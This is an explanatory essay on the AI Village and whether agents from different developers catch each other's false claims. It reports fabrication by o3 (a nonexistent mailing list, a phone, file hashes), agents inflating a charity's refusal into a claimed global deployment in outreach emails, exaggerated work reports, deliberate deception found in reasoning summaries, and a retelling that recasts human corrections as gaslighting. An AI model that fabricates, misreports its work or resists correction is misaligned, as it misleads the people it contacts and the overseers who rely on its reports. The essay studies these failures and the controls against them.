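# Whether AI agents from different developers catch each other's errors: the evidence from the AI Village

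## What the AI Village is and what counts as catching an error

The AI Village is an experiment, which anyone can watch, in which AI agents from several developers work on common goals. Sage, which Hindustan Times' *Bot on earth?* (2026) describes as a UK-based non-profit, has run it every weekday since April 2025 through its AI Digest project. Each agent is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that software runs in a loop with tools, a memory file and a computer so that it can act as well as answer questions. The agents have raised money for charity, held an event in a San Francisco park, run competing merchandise shops and built a website meant to help poor households find benefits.

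Companies increasingly put several agents on one job and hope that they will review each other's work. Kozobarich, an outside observer of the Village, points out in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that current checking features depend to some degree on all the agents coming from one model family, meaning one developer's line of models, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and o-series, or Google's Gemini. The Village mixes families, so it is one of the few places to see whether an agent notices when another developer's agent says something false. In *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* (2026), the organisers suggest that a varied group might resist some kinds of cheating because its members catch different instances of it, but they leave the question open.

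### Who is in the Village and what they share

Every agent has its own Linux computer with internet access, a Google account with email, and a memory file. The agents share a group chat, any Google documents they open to one another and, in later goals, code repositories in a common GitHub organisation. By default they do not see each other's screens, mailboxes or reasoning. In *How the AI Village works*, the organisers' FAQ of June 2026, Binksmith lists what goes into an agent's prompt, and the only material from other agents is their chat messages. An agent that wants to check what another claims to have read in an email has to ask for the text or find other evidence.

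The Village began with four agents running for two hours a day: GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. It has grown a good deal since.

| Period | Agents | Hours per weekday |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 4 | 2 |
| July to September 2025 | 7 | 3 |
| October to December 2025 | 10 or 11 | 4 to 5 |
| June 2026 | over 15 | 4 |
| Summer 2026 | 27 | 8 |

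The 2025 figures come from Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, the June 2026 figures from Binksmith, and the last row from Kozobarich. At the newest count, in late August 2026, the Village had 27 agents, each on a different model, and a side Village that humans can join had 11 more. According to the current FAQ on the AI Village newsletter, the agents work from 9am to 5pm Pacific time. That makes 216 agent-hours per day, up from 8, and the organisers admit that they now look into only a fraction of what happens. They have opened the full transcripts to researchers, and AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* page advertises grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for people who study them.

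The mix of developers changed over time, which limits what any one month can show. For the first three weeks, all the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Gemini 2.5 Pro joined on 24 April 2025, according to AI Digest's timeline. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, stayed from August to October 2025 and never learned to use the tools well. DeepSeek-V3.2, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, joined late that year and works only through text commands because it cannot process screenshots. The organisers also removed o3, an OpenAI model, after it had spread false information for months. The later Village therefore lacks one of its main sources of errors, and a month in 2026 with few errors caught may have had fewer to catch.

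Since the group became large, the organisers have usually split the chat into two rooms. The #best room holds the most capable model from each leading developer plus the best open-source model, and #rest holds all the others. In May 2026, #best had Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, according to the organisers' opening message in AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026). Because each model in #best comes from a different developer, any error that one agent finds in another's work there is a catch between developers. In #rest, which has several Claude, GPT and Gemini models, the agent that catches an error may come from the same developer as the one that made it.

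Except that DeepSeek cannot see images, the agents run on nearly the same scaffolding, the software that feeds a model its prompts and carries out its actions. Some models get a few extra reminders. The Gemini agents, for example, are told to look up a button's coordinates before clicking it. Differences between model families in how they treat errors therefore probably don't come mainly from the scaffolding.

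Corrections can also come from humans, though their role has shrunk. In the early months, any viewer could write in the group chat. Binksmith gives the open period as April to August 2025, while Tekofsky says the chat closed midway through the merchandise contest, which started on 26 June. A human may therefore have prompted a correction from spring 2025, which can only be checked by reading the chat. The organisers now typically send a message to open each goal, then one to four steering messages a week. Strangers still email the agents, but the agents often do not read these emails.

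### One agent's loop, and where a falsehood gets in

An agent works in sessions of about 40 actions. For each action, the Village's server sends the model a prompt with four parts: a description of its situation, tools and current goal; its memory file; the recent chat messages; and its recent actions, with the thoughts that accompanied them. The model replies with one action, such as clicking a point on the screen, typing text, running a command or posting a message. The server carries out the action, takes a screenshot and sends a new prompt that includes the screenshot.

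After some 40 actions comes memory consolidation, the step at which the agent condenses what it has done into the notes that its next session will read. The agent writes down whatever it wants to keep, and the server adds the note to the end of the memory file. A new session then starts with the updated file and only a limited stretch of recent history. When the file grows past a maximum length, which the organisers call uncommon, the agent has to rewrite the whole of it to be shorter. There is a lower limit as well. Gemini 3.1 Pro once tried to cut a file of roughly 13,500 characters down to about 4,000, and the software rejected the attempt because a rewrite must keep at least 7,500. (This comes from a day's summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which AI Digest marks as possibly inaccurate, although the summary does reproduce Gemini's own message.)

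A false statement can enter at almost any point in this loop. The model may misread a screenshot or fill a gap in its information with something plausible. It may copy a false claim from the chat, a shared document or an email. In the early months, some human viewers fed the agents nonsense for fun. Agents can also use a tool to search the Village's history, but another AI writes the answer after reading the transcript of the period, so its mistakes look to the agent like facts from the record.

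Consolidation does a different kind of damage. It can turn a doubtful statement into a firm one without anyone adding anything. Within a session, as Kozobarich observes, agents often notice when the screen does not match what they think they did, and they can check their action logs. In the next session, the agent has little besides the note. If the note reads "I checked the document thoroughly", the same agent reading it a few minutes later can't tell from it which pages were checked or whether there was any doubt about the result. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a fair description of this: "My memory preserves the conclusions and discards the generative middle." Hedges are an obvious thing to drop because they take up characters and rarely help with the next task.

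In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky describes a habit of o3's that fits this account. When o3 got stuck setting up a Twitter account, it proposed a made-up name and password as placeholders. This was harmless as long as they stayed labelled as made up. Tekofsky suspected that the label would get lost as o3's memory shrank. After comparing o3 with the other agents, Tekofsky concluded that it invented data and later forgot the data was fake far more often than they did. The post gives a handful of examples and no count, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular rate.

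### The stages of an error episode

An agent can spot a false claim and still fail to change anything, so whether agents "catch each other's errors" is more than one question. An episode has up to five stages.

1. False claim. An agent presents something untrue or unsupported as fact, in the chat, in a document, in an email or in its own notes.
2. Exposure. The claim reaches at least one other agent, through its prompt or through a file or web page that it opens.
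3. Adoption or catch. Adoption means that another agent repeats the claim, records it or acts on it. A catch means that an agent other than the author says that a specific claim is false or unsupported, and is right.
4. Correction. The group stops acting on the claim after a catch.
5. Retention. The correction survives in the agents' memory files and the claim does not return.

In the third stage of a single episode, one agent may adopt a claim that another challenges, or the same agent may do both on different days. Joint reinforcement occurs when several agents adopt a claim and each treats the others' agreement as evidence for it. A challenge counts as a catch only if it is right, because an agent that challenges everything will challenge every real error along with many sound statements. A challenge to a sound claim or action is a false alarm, and false alarms have to be counted separately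 from catches.

Here is an invented case that goes through all five. Three agents are organising a talk at a town library. The GPT agent emails the library to ask for a room on Saturday and gets an automatic reply that the request has arrived. At consolidation it writes "library replied re Saturday, looks fine". When it later rewrites its memory, it shortens this to "library confirmed Saturday", and it posts that in the chat. This is the false claim, a distortion of a real reply. The Claude agent and the Gemini agent both have the message in their next prompts, so they are exposed; an agent in the other chat room is not.

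The Claude agent adopts the date by putting it on the event's web page. The GPT agent then cites the page as a sign that the date is settled, and the Claude agent cites the GPT agent's message when somebody asks. The two agents now cite each other, but their only evidence is one automatic email. Meanwhile, the Gemini agent opens the library's public calendar and finds no booking for Saturday. It makes a catch across families by writing in the chat that the booking seems not to exist and asking the GPT agent to post the library's reply. The GPT agent rereads the email and the Claude agent takes the date off the page, which completes the correction.

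Three sessions later, the GPT agent's memory file holds an old line, "library confirmed Saturday", and a newer one, "booking problem raised, dealt with". The file is too long, so the agent has to rewrite it, and it combines the two lines into "Library confirmed Saturday, booking problem solved." The claim is back, and it now looks as if someone had checked it. Retention has failed, although every earlier stage succeeded.

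The last step draws on real events. Tekofsky found a memory file in which Claude Opus 4.1 had recorded both that a charity had turned down its tool and that another agent counted the charity's reply as an endorsement, without reconciling the two. Agents can also fail to follow a correct note. On a day in May 2026 that the organisers devoted to improving memory, Claude Opus 4.7 reported that it had sent duplicate feedback although its memory contained a rule against doing so, and concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves". GPT-5.5 agreed and wrote a script that blocks a duplicate message unless the agent first fills in a short form. A correction in a memory file is therefore weak evidence that the agent has retained it, and judging an episode requires looking at what the agent does in later sessions.

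### What a cross-family catch is not

A cross-family catch occurs when an agent finds an error made by an agent from a different model family. In spring 2025, for example, viewers pressed the agents to hold a public vote on whether o3 should remain the group's leader, and o3 announced a result in its own favour without checking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked the votes and found that 9 of 13 were against. This is a cross-family catch because o3's claim was specific and false, Claude's correction was right, and the two models come from different developers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

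Quite a few events in the transcripts resemble catches but do not meet the definition. The simplest is an agent correcting itself. The organisers report seeing this as well as agents correcting one another, but an agent working alone might have done the same, so self-correction is not evidence that the presence of other agents helps. The line is blurry when an agent withdraws a claim right after someone else asks a question about it. If the question did not say that anything was wrong, it does not count as a catch, though it may well have caused the correction.

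When one Claude model corrects another, that is evidence for having a second agent as a reviewer, but it does not show whether a reviewer from another developer, such as a GPT or Gemini model, would have done better or worse. Pairs from the same family in the Village nearly always consist of two different models, such as an Opus and a Haiku, because the organisers generally run one instance of each. The exception was a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5, which they ran in different scaffolding for comparison.

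Corrections by humans are easy to credit to the agents by mistake, because the chat afterwards shows an agent announcing that something was wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet once reported that it had sent outreach emails and had pages for its shop on Instagram and Google. A fan wrote to it and pointed out that none of this had happened, so the fan caught the error, regardless of what the agents did next.

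Silence is the hardest case to classify. An agent that sees a false claim and does not repeat it may have noticed the error, or may have been busy with something else. Tekofsky's post describes Gemini 2.5 Pro sending seven accurate emails in the same outreach campaigns in which the Claude agents sent many inaccurate ones, but this alone does not show whether Gemini noticed the others' errors. The agents' published reasoning can help here, since an agent sometimes expresses a doubt in its thoughts and never posts it. Such a doubt still does not count as a catch, because the other agents never see it and so cannot act on it.

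### Kinds of false statement

The definitions so far do not depend on why an agent said something false. But the reason affects how another agent could find out, so some cases are worth separating.

Most of the famous Village errors are confabulations, false statements that a model presents as fact with no sign that it intends to deceive. The more common word is hallucination, which *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary on AI and misinformation, uses for confident falsehoods from systems with no understanding of accuracy and no intent to deceive. For example, OpenAI's o3 told the other agents that it had a phone and could call venues, and it invented a 93-person contact list for the park event. Confabulations like these are in principle the easiest to catch, because anyone can ask to see the phone or the list.

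Exaggeration overstates something that did happen. For example, Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 benchmark tests when it had done only a fraction of them. Another agent that checks such a claim will find some real work and may stop looking. The boundary between exaggeration and confabulation is not sharp. Claude Opus 4.1 reported that it was winning at Mahjong when it had opened the game and clicked on tiles but had not matched a single pair, so its claim had little basis in what it had done.

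Misperception is a false statement that follows from misreading what is on the screen. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly missed the button it meant to click and reported that the website was broken. Other agents made similar errors. According to another AI-written summary in AI Digest's timeline, which carries a warning about accuracy, the agents found in September 2025 that they could not reproduce 48% of the bugs they had reported. Another agent can try the same button, but only on a different computer. A success there does not quite prove that the first computer works, so the agent that reported the bug can still reply that its own machine is faulty.

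Stated intent to deceive, which is rare, means that a model's reasoning contains a plan to make something up and the model then does so. In November 2025 Tekofsky wrote that the organisers had not noticed a clear instance among 16 models. They then went through 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 instances, including fake web addresses and reports of actions that never took place. That is about 0.06% of the summaries, not of all false statements. The count is better read as a minimum, because a model can presumably mislead on purpose without writing down its intent. The other agents do not see this reasoning in their prompts, so a planned falsehood looks the same to them as an honest mistake.

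## A false belief that agents from three developers shared

The best-known false belief in the Village was that a 93-person mailing list existed. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 made up the list, and all four agents in the Village then spent days looking for it. The agents were o3 from OpenAI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google. The error should have been easy to catch, because none of them had ever seen the list and any of them could have asked o3 to open it.

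### From a remark to a file

In May and June 2025 the agents were trying to write an interactive story, "Resonance", and hold an in-person event for 100 people to celebrate it. o3 was in charge of finding a venue but didn't find one. In 26 days it sent one email to a venue, while Sonnet sent three and Opus sent four. An organiser finally told the agents to stop looking and pick a public park. o3 picked Dolores Park in San Francisco, and Sonnet made a sign-up form and began promoting the event on Twitter.

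The group then needed guests, and o3 cited a mailing list of 93 people and a "personal alumni slack" (a private chat group of its own), neither of which existed. o3 told Sonnet to look up the list. Sonnet took this as an instruction to make a file and created an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".

Catching the error at this point would have taken almost no effort. o3 had asked for a lookup, and the correct answer was that there was nothing to look up. Instead, the group now had a file with the right number in its name. The word "export" probably made things worse, because an empty export suggests that a fuller source exists and the copying failed.

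All four agents then tried to recover the contents. They spent hours searching Google Drive, and o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for files that were not there, according to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote this history of the goal, which is on the organisers' site and carries a warning about inaccuracies. A SHA-256 hash is a string of characters that a program computes from a file's contents. Nobody can compute one without the file, so a reported hash looks like proof that o3 had the file open to any agent that does not try to recompute it.

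Opus eventually tried to "rebuild" the list from addresses in its own mailbox, but found only the other agents and the organisers' helpdesk. Sonnet did much the same and added three venues. o3 later added some media outlets around San Francisco. This was about the clearest evidence the agents could have got that the list did not exist, since 93 real contacts would have left some trace in somebody's mail.

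The organisers write that all four agents, including Gemini, searched, but they do not describe anything specific that Gemini did. In the recap, AI Digest says Gemini sided sometimes with the better-grounded Claudes and sometimes with o3. There is therefore good evidence that the belief spread from OpenAI's model to Anthropic's, but for Google's model there is only a general statement.

### Which four days

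AI Digest writes that the search took four days, and Tekofsky writes that it took more than eight hours of every agent's time. The two figures are consistent, because the agents ran for two hours each weekday. They worked on the whole goal for 48 hours over 24 weekdays, so the search took about a sixth of their time.

The dates are harder to establish. Those in the table come from the Village's day numbers, converted using AI Digest's timeline, on which Day 1 is 2 April 2025.

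| Village day | Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 16 May | The goal begins |
| 63 | 3 June | The goal history describes the list and the search |
| 70 | 10 June | An organiser tells the agents to pick a park |
| 73 | 13 June | An organiser tells the agents that their memory is wrong |
| 76 | 16 June | Opus finds eight real sign-ups |
| 78 | 18 June | The event takes place |

The goal history places the list a week before the park decision, while the recap places it after. If the recap's order is right, the four-day search fits 10 to 13 June, a run of four weekdays that ends with the organiser's message. If the goal history is right, o3 mentioned the list by 3 June, and the false belief lasted up to ten days, including four days of hard searching.

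The recap's version seems a little more likely. The goal history prints the organiser's message of Day 73 under its entry for Day 63, so it evidently groups events from different days under one heading. But that entry gives an exact time, 18:47, which is a reason not to dismiss it. The organisers' pages have inconsistent dates elsewhere too. The timeline says another agent, o4-mini, joined on 22 May, but an organiser's message timestamped 19 May calls it new "today". The chat log would settle the matter, and researchers can request it as part of AI Village's dataset.

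On 13 June the organiser, Adam, wrote that the agents seemed to believe their sign-up form had received responses which were then lost, and that this was categorically wrong. His message does not mention a mailing list, but the goal history treats this as the same false belief. It may well be, because agents that start from an empty file named "export" could easily come to believe that 93 people had signed up and that the data had gone missing. But the agents could also have invented the lost responses separately from the list.

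### How the agents became each other's evidence

Joint reinforcement does not require anyone to lie or even to argue. In this case it took four steps.

o3 made a claim in the chat. Sonnet turned the claim into a file, which outlasted the conversation. At memory consolidation the agents wrote the list into their notes. AI Digest describes this as a general weakness of the other agents, which tended to take o3's statements at face value and record them as facts. From then on each agent read about the list in its own memory, where nothing marked it as hearsay from o3. Finally the agents searched, and the searching produced more messages and more notes about the list.

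After a few days, an agent could draw on its own memory, the other agents' messages, a file in Drive and a history of joint work, but all of it went back to one remark. Invented numbers can illustrate how much this matters. Suppose an agent thinks the list is as likely to exist as not, and considers a colleague's note about it twice as likely if the list exists as if it doesn't. One note moves the odds that the list exists to 2 to 1. Four notes by agents that had each seen the list for themselves would move them to 16 to 1. If three of the notes merely copy the fourth, the odds should stay at 2 to 1, so an agent that treats all four as independent puts the odds eight times too high.

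Each failure to find the contact list made it less likely that the list existed, so the search should have weakened the agents' belief in it. The agents apparently treated each failure as unfinished work instead. A note such as "still looking for the contact list" implies that the list exists, and the next session starts from that assumption.

In the same weeks, Gemini made art for the story and emailed an image to all the agents, but they ignored it. AI Digest has no explanation for why the group remembered an imaginary list but not a real picture. Possibly the list gave every agent a task, and so a reason to write notes, whereas the picture needed only one agent to paste it into the slides.

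One agent remembered events accurately but still shared the false belief. The day after the event, the organisers asked the four agents to recount how they had organised it. According to *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, three of them invented so much that their accounts were useless, while Opus got it right. Yet Opus had searched for the list like the others, and had tried to rebuild it. An agent can accurately report what it read and did, and still hold a false belief because what it read was false.

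Tekofsky attributes the error to "sycophantic agreement", the tendency of models trained to please users to go along with whatever others say. That is plausible, but the agents also had a more ordinary reason to believe o3, because they could not see its mailbox or screen and people usually know who is on their own contact lists. A more sceptical model would help if agreeableness was the cause, but if the cause was that nobody could look at o3's evidence, even a sceptical model would have had to demand the list and refuse to proceed without it. Nobody has rerun the episode to test these explanations.

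### Who doubted, and what ended the search

No account names an agent that said the list was not real. Several humans said so repeatedly, but the agents kept searching. By the definitions used here, the episode contains no catch, either within a family or across families. The accounts are summaries, so an agent may have voiced a doubt that nobody recorded, but any such doubt had no effect.

The agents had some reason to ignore the humans. Some viewers used the open chat to spread a "Liberation protocol" or to request emails about budgies, and an agent could not easily tell a viewer who was correcting it from one who was toying with it. But the agents took plenty of advice from viewers, for instance on how to paste a link. They resisted correction on a point where it contradicted their own notes.

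On 13 June the organiser, Adam, told the agents that "one of you hallucinated that and then you all recorded it to your memory". His message probably ended the search. Adam had authority over the Village, and he also explained why the agents remembered something that had never happened. An agent told only that there was no list would have had to choose between the speaker and its own memory. With Adam's explanation, it could accept the correction and still make sense of its notes.

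The sources leave some doubt about this. In its recap, AI Digest says only that the agents gave up after four days and recognised that the list had never existed. They had also run out of places to look. According to the goal history, three days after Adam's message Opus finally checked the sign-up form itself instead of the group's notes about it, and found eight people on it.

### The document whose denial looked like gaslighting

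Kozobarich describes agents that made up a document and spent a day searching for it. When humans told them that it did not exist, the agents took this for gaslighting and pointed to their logs, but the logs recorded only their search and their discussion of whether the document was real.

This may be the same incident as the contact list. The outline is the same, and the Village history that Kozobarich quotes calls it the moment when agents "first" faced such a denial. If the incidents were separate, either something very similar happened in the Village's first two months or the writer of that history overlooked the list. But Kozobarich gives neither a date nor the document's name, and describes one day of searching, while the organisers describe four. The recap also ends with the agents accepting that the list never existed, whereas in the Village history they "chose to trust their collective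 experience".

A copy of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that history. It joined the Village months after the event and knew about it only from records, which could explain both differences. There was probably one incident, which a later agent retold in a way that flattered the agents, but nobody has established this. The list and the document should not be counted as two independent cases. If they describe the same incident, the account became less accurate after the search ended, because the agents had admitted a mistake and the later version presented it to their successors as a principled stand against authority.

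### False claims that did less damage

o3 invented two other things for the same event. In the first hours of the goal it made up a budget and began looking for venues that the group could rent with it. Viewers reminded the agents that they had no money. Sonnet nonetheless negotiated with a venue by email until it learned that the place cost $7,500. A price ended that line of work, and the agents moved on to free venues. On the day of the event itself, Gemini checked the funds and found zero, a check that would have been more useful a month earlier.

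The other invention was o3's phone. When the Oakland library did not answer emails, Opus concluded that someone would have to call, but realised that it could not do so itself. Sonnet asked the organisers to call. o3 insisted that it could handle the calls. The two Claudes did not rely on o3's phone, or at least not entirely, apparently because they better understood what an agent can do. But no account describes either of them telling o3 that it had no phone, so this does not count as catching the error. A viewer then offered to call, and pointed out that the library took bookings online.

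Tekofsky connects such inventions with o3's habit of filling gaps. When the organisers gave agents fresh memories and asked them to make personal websites, o3 invented a person, Alex Doe, to write about. It also tended to claim ownership of whatever the group needed, including the leadership and a survey account that belonged to Opus. Such claims can be hard for other agents to question because they would normally expect the owner to know the facts.

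On 25 June, a week after the event, o3 said that the team had been tracking "Mind/Body/Voice metrics since March" and had become 18% faster, although the Village had only started in April. According to AI Digest's *Holiday*, another summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, o3 admitted when pressed that the document existed only in its private drafts. Opus and Sonnet confirmed that they had never seen it in the shared Drive. The timestamps around the exchange are less than half an hour apart.

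Saying "I have never seen it" on the first day would have been enough to stop the search for the mailing list. It is unclear from the summary whether a viewer or an agent questioned o3, so the two Claudes may only have confirmed an error that someone else had caught, and this time there was no file for them to find.

A human, Adam, made the quickest correction of the period. o4-mini, another OpenAI model, joined on 19 May and tried to share a draft of "Resonance" that nobody could find in Drive. It said the story was about 4,500 words long, though it had never opened the story and the text was spread across several documents. Adam told o4-mini that it was making things up and that this would confuse the other agents. His message came ten minutes after the point where the goal history's account of the incident begins.

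The other agents had looked for the draft and failed to find it, which was evidence against o4-mini, but the history doesn't show any of them concluding that o4-mini was wrong. Adam's reply may have worked partly because it came before the number could become established in anyone's notes. It is hard to be sure, because the organisers replaced o4-mini with Opus three days later.

### Gemini's broken computer

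Gemini 2.5 Pro spread a false belief about the agents' own equipment. During the merchandise contest of summer 2025, it spent most of two weeks failing to list a product and reported a series of faults: a password manager that blocked a form, a "Publish" button that did not respond, and a drawing program that opened by itself. Its memoir's human editors note that most of these bugs were Gemini's own misclicks and wrongly filled fields. An organiser who looked into the problem on Day 100 found the same.

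The belief persisted for two reasons. First, Gemini had recorded repeated interface errors in its memory, so it expected the next failed click to be the system's fault too. Tekofsky wonders whether a fresh copy of the model would have developed the same pattern. Second, some of the complaints had a basis, so a colleague who dismissed every report would sometimes have been wrong. The editors concede that Gemini's terminal did have a problem at one point. In June, if the AI-written summary in AI Digest is right, Gemini fixed a badly lagging browser by turning off its hardware acceleration.

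Tekofsky writes that Gemini's claims led other agents to doubt their own computers. She gives no example and doesn't say which agents were affected, for how long or with what result. This is weaker evidence than the mailing list, but it does show how a false belief can spread without agents agreeing on a particular fact, since an agent that has read about broken buttons all week can blame the button when its own click misses.

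o3 had the same weakness and knew it. AI Digest's *o3*, the model's profile page, quotes what it told the others when they gave each other "therapy" in autumn 2025: it tended to blame outside bugs where its own approach was at fault. It asked them to say, "Ground-truth check—can anyone else reproduce this, or is it just me?"

Gemini got that kind of help in 2026, after it had come to believe that a hostile intelligence was working through its computer and had written a manifesto about it. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that the organisers asked the other agents to step in. Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.6 suggested to Gemini that it might be wrong. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 urged it to leave its firewall alone, and a newer Gemini model tried to take over Gemini's computer without asking. After nine minutes Gemini gave up the belief, and the correction was still in its memory a week later.

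In this case, agents caught an error across model families, and the correction lasted to some extent. The organisers arranged the intervention, though, so it does not show that the agents would have stepped in unasked. It also corrected only the more far-fetched part of the error. Gemini stopped blaming an adversary but went back to blaming bugs, while it continued to misclick.

### Why Gradient Institute calls diversity a limited barrier

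The fullest outside analysis of the mailing list is in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report that Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The report distinguishes several ways for errors to spread among agents. In a cascade, one agent accepts another's wrong output and passes it on. In "shared-understanding drift", the facts that a group works with stop matching reality, even though each agent reasons validly from them. Reid and colleagues see the list as a cascade that started a drift, in which o3's invention spread and became a convention that the group then defended.

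This explains the four days better than sycophancy does, because it covers the period after everyone had agreed. Reid and colleagues add that existing tests measure how easily an agent switches to a wrong answer, but not how firmly it holds that answer afterwards. "Validly" is a bit generous, because Sonnet had made the empty file itself, and an agent that finds an empty file might ask who made it.

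Their claim that the shared files carried the belief from agent to agent "with no message ever being sent" is doubtful. They also report that o3 asked Sonnet to look up the list, which is a message, and the agents were all in one chat. This matters in practice because a control on files would have been enough to stop the belief if files alone had spread it.

They discuss several such controls and call none of them a clean fix. Monitoring could have shown humans that a file had appeared without a source. Tagging each file with its creator and the evidence for its contents would have let the agents distinguish an empty file that Sonnet had made from a list that someone had found. This looks like the best proposal, because it targets the step at which agents began to treat a claim as a real object. It would work only if agents read the tags. Kozobarich observes that Village agents write exhaustive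 records but rarely reread them, so the tag would probably have to appear in the prompt whenever an agent opened the file.

They call using models from different companies "a real but limited barrier", because the Village group was already mixed and the error spread anyway. This one case is enough to show that a mixed group is not sufficient protection, since agents from three developers all accepted a false belief that any of them could have questioned.

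This case neither supports nor refutes the claim that the benefit of mixing developers is "real". Reid and colleagues base that claim on the general argument that agents built on one model share blind spots. Measuring the effect of mixing in June 2025 would require a second group of agents, all from one developer, faced with the same invented list. Four copies of o3 might have searched for it for a month, or one of them might have noticed on the first afternoon that it was invented.

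The group was also less diverse than "three developers" suggests. Two of the four agents were from Anthropic, and all four had the same kind of memory file and shared a chat and a Drive. However much the models differed, each agent read the false claim in its own notes. A group whose members kept records in different ways, or in which one agent could not see the others' notes, would have tested diversity better.

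### Removing o3

The last remedy that Reid and colleagues discuss is to ban the offending agent, as the Village eventually did with o3. The model's profile page gives its retirement date as 30 November 2025, but its memory file gives 28 November. The later date may just be when someone updated the page, since 30 November was a Sunday. Either way, o3 stayed for more than five months after the search for the list.

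In that time o3 had a lot of influence. AI Digest counts 192 requests from o3 to other agents, who agreed to 96% of them and carried out 71%. The numbers cover tasks, not factual claims, and they do not show any special deference to o3, which itself agreed to all 51 requests it received from other agents. Agreement was the normal response in the Village, and that was enough to give influence to an agent that often made things up.

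Reid and colleagues say that o3's removal came late, and an operator can remove agents only from its own platform. Removal also doesn't correct false claims that the remaining agents have already written into their memories, and retired agents can return with their own memories intact. It did stop new inventions from o3. Tekofsky reports that GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, had not shown o3's habit of hallucinating resources such as a phone or a budget, so newer models may have partly solved the problem that removal was meant to address. Binksmith wrote in June 2026 that the organisers had not needed to retire a disruptive agent for many months.

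The other agents were still willing to adopt a colleague's story after o3 left. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, a reconstruction by the viewer floomf2653, reports that in August 2026 GLM-5.2 described a range of messages about an unpaid loan as one coordinated pressure campaign, and that Claude agents adopted the description and wrote it into their memories.

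## Exaggeration within one model family, and silence from the others

o3 invented the mailing list from nothing. The Village's other well-known false claim, about the charity Heifer International, began with real emails in which the charity said no. Four Claude agents turned the refusal into an endorsement and then into a worldwide rollout, while agents from OpenAI and Google worked alongside them.

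### How a refusal became an endorsement

On 20 October 2025 the organisers asked the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built a web page where people could check whether they qualify for more than 15 public benefit programmes across six countries. According to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), another goal history by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agents first planned to promote the page on Reddit. Reddit blocked them, so on 28 October they switched to emailing charities and had contacted more than 50 organisations by the end of the day.

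Only Heifer sent a real answer. According to Tekofsky, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 each received an explicit refusal from a different Heifer representative. Kozobarich mentions one reply and thinks it was probably automated, which is less plausible if two people wrote. Opus 4.1 responded calmly to its refusal. Sonnet 4.5 responded with delight, reasoning that "this shows they read and reviewed our tool". Heifer had told Sonnet 4.5 only that the charity could not accept the request and had a complex selection procedure.

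Sonnet 4.5 then told the group that Heifer had "declined" the tool but also "validated" it, and called this "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people already use or approve of a product. The other agents could have objected without seeing Sonnet's mailbox, because its message included the refusal, whereas to question o3's mailing list they would have had to ask to see it. No account records an objection. Kozobarich adds that the agents wrote the endorsement into memory as something all later outreach had to include.

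The claim then grew from email to email. Tekofsky gives these examples:

| Agent | What it told recipients about Heifer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Heifer finds the tool "valuable"; Heifer tested its loading speed (o3 had done that); a Senior Director tested it |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Heifer has fully adopted the tool, and one or two more charities are joining |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Much the same as Haiku on Heifer, plus praise from Heifer for the tool's potential in addiction recovery |
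| Claude Opus 4.1 | Heifer has validated the tool and is deploying it globally |

Kozobarich quotes a version of the claim in which Heifer's teams were checking the eligibility of more than 100 million people in real time and had cut manual screening time by 90%. According to AI Digest, nobody had used the agents' tools, and the working version was password-protected.

If AI Digest's dates are right, most of the inflation took place in two four-hour sessions. AI Digest dates the refusal to 29 October and reports that the agents cited Heifer as social proof in follow-up emails the same day. They spent all of 31 October on an indentation error in a configuration file.

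The false premise spread through the chat, but the embellishments appeared in private emails. Tekofsky nonetheless found that 3.7 Sonnet had independently made up roughly the same things as Haiku. The two may have had some text in common, because the agents pasted email templates into the chat when their document links broke. Still, it looks as if one agent supplied the premise and the others exaggerated it in similar ways while trying to write persuasive emails.

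AI Digest's official history of the goal includes a mild form of the claim. It describes Heifer as having "at least reviewed the screener", which Sonnet 4.5 had inferred from the refusal. Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the history, so a reader who checked the agents' claim there would find partial support from the same model that first made it.

### Two notes in one memory file

Opus 4.1 was best placed to stop the claim, because it had a refusal from Heifer in its inbox. In its first emails, it combined that refusal with Sonnet's social proof. Tekofsky finds this understandable, since Opus had no reason to expect Sonnet to be wrong, and one Heifer employee might have liked a tool that another turned down. But over tens of emails, Opus came to claim a global deployment, which neither reply could support.

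Forgetting does not explain this, because both the refusal and Sonnet's claim were in the memory file that Opus read before every action. Tekofsky calls the result "doublethink", meaning that the model held two contradictory beliefs without noticing, but the term doesn't explain why this happened.

Opus may have used the two notes differently. It could reuse the endorsement in the next email, and if the agents had recorded it as required content, it was close to an instruction. The refusal called for no further action, so an agent on its thirtieth pitch could keep using the endorsement and never have a reason to look at the refusal. If this is right, Opus needed something to make it compare the notes before sending the email, and a longer or more accurate memory would not have helped much.

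A colleague could have done that only if it knew the facts. It is unclear whether Opus ever told the others about its refusal. If it didn't, they had only Sonnet's version, which reported the refusal amid good news.

### What GPT-5 and Gemini did

Tekofsky found the same pattern in GPT-5's emails, both about Heifer and in made-up endorsements. By the definitions used here, GPT-5 adopted the Claudes' claim, so the error crossed from one developer's models to another's, as o3's mailing list had. GPT-5 differed from the Claudes mostly in volume. It sent only seven emails, while the four Claudes attempted about 300 across this goal and the next, in which the agents promoted a puzzle game.

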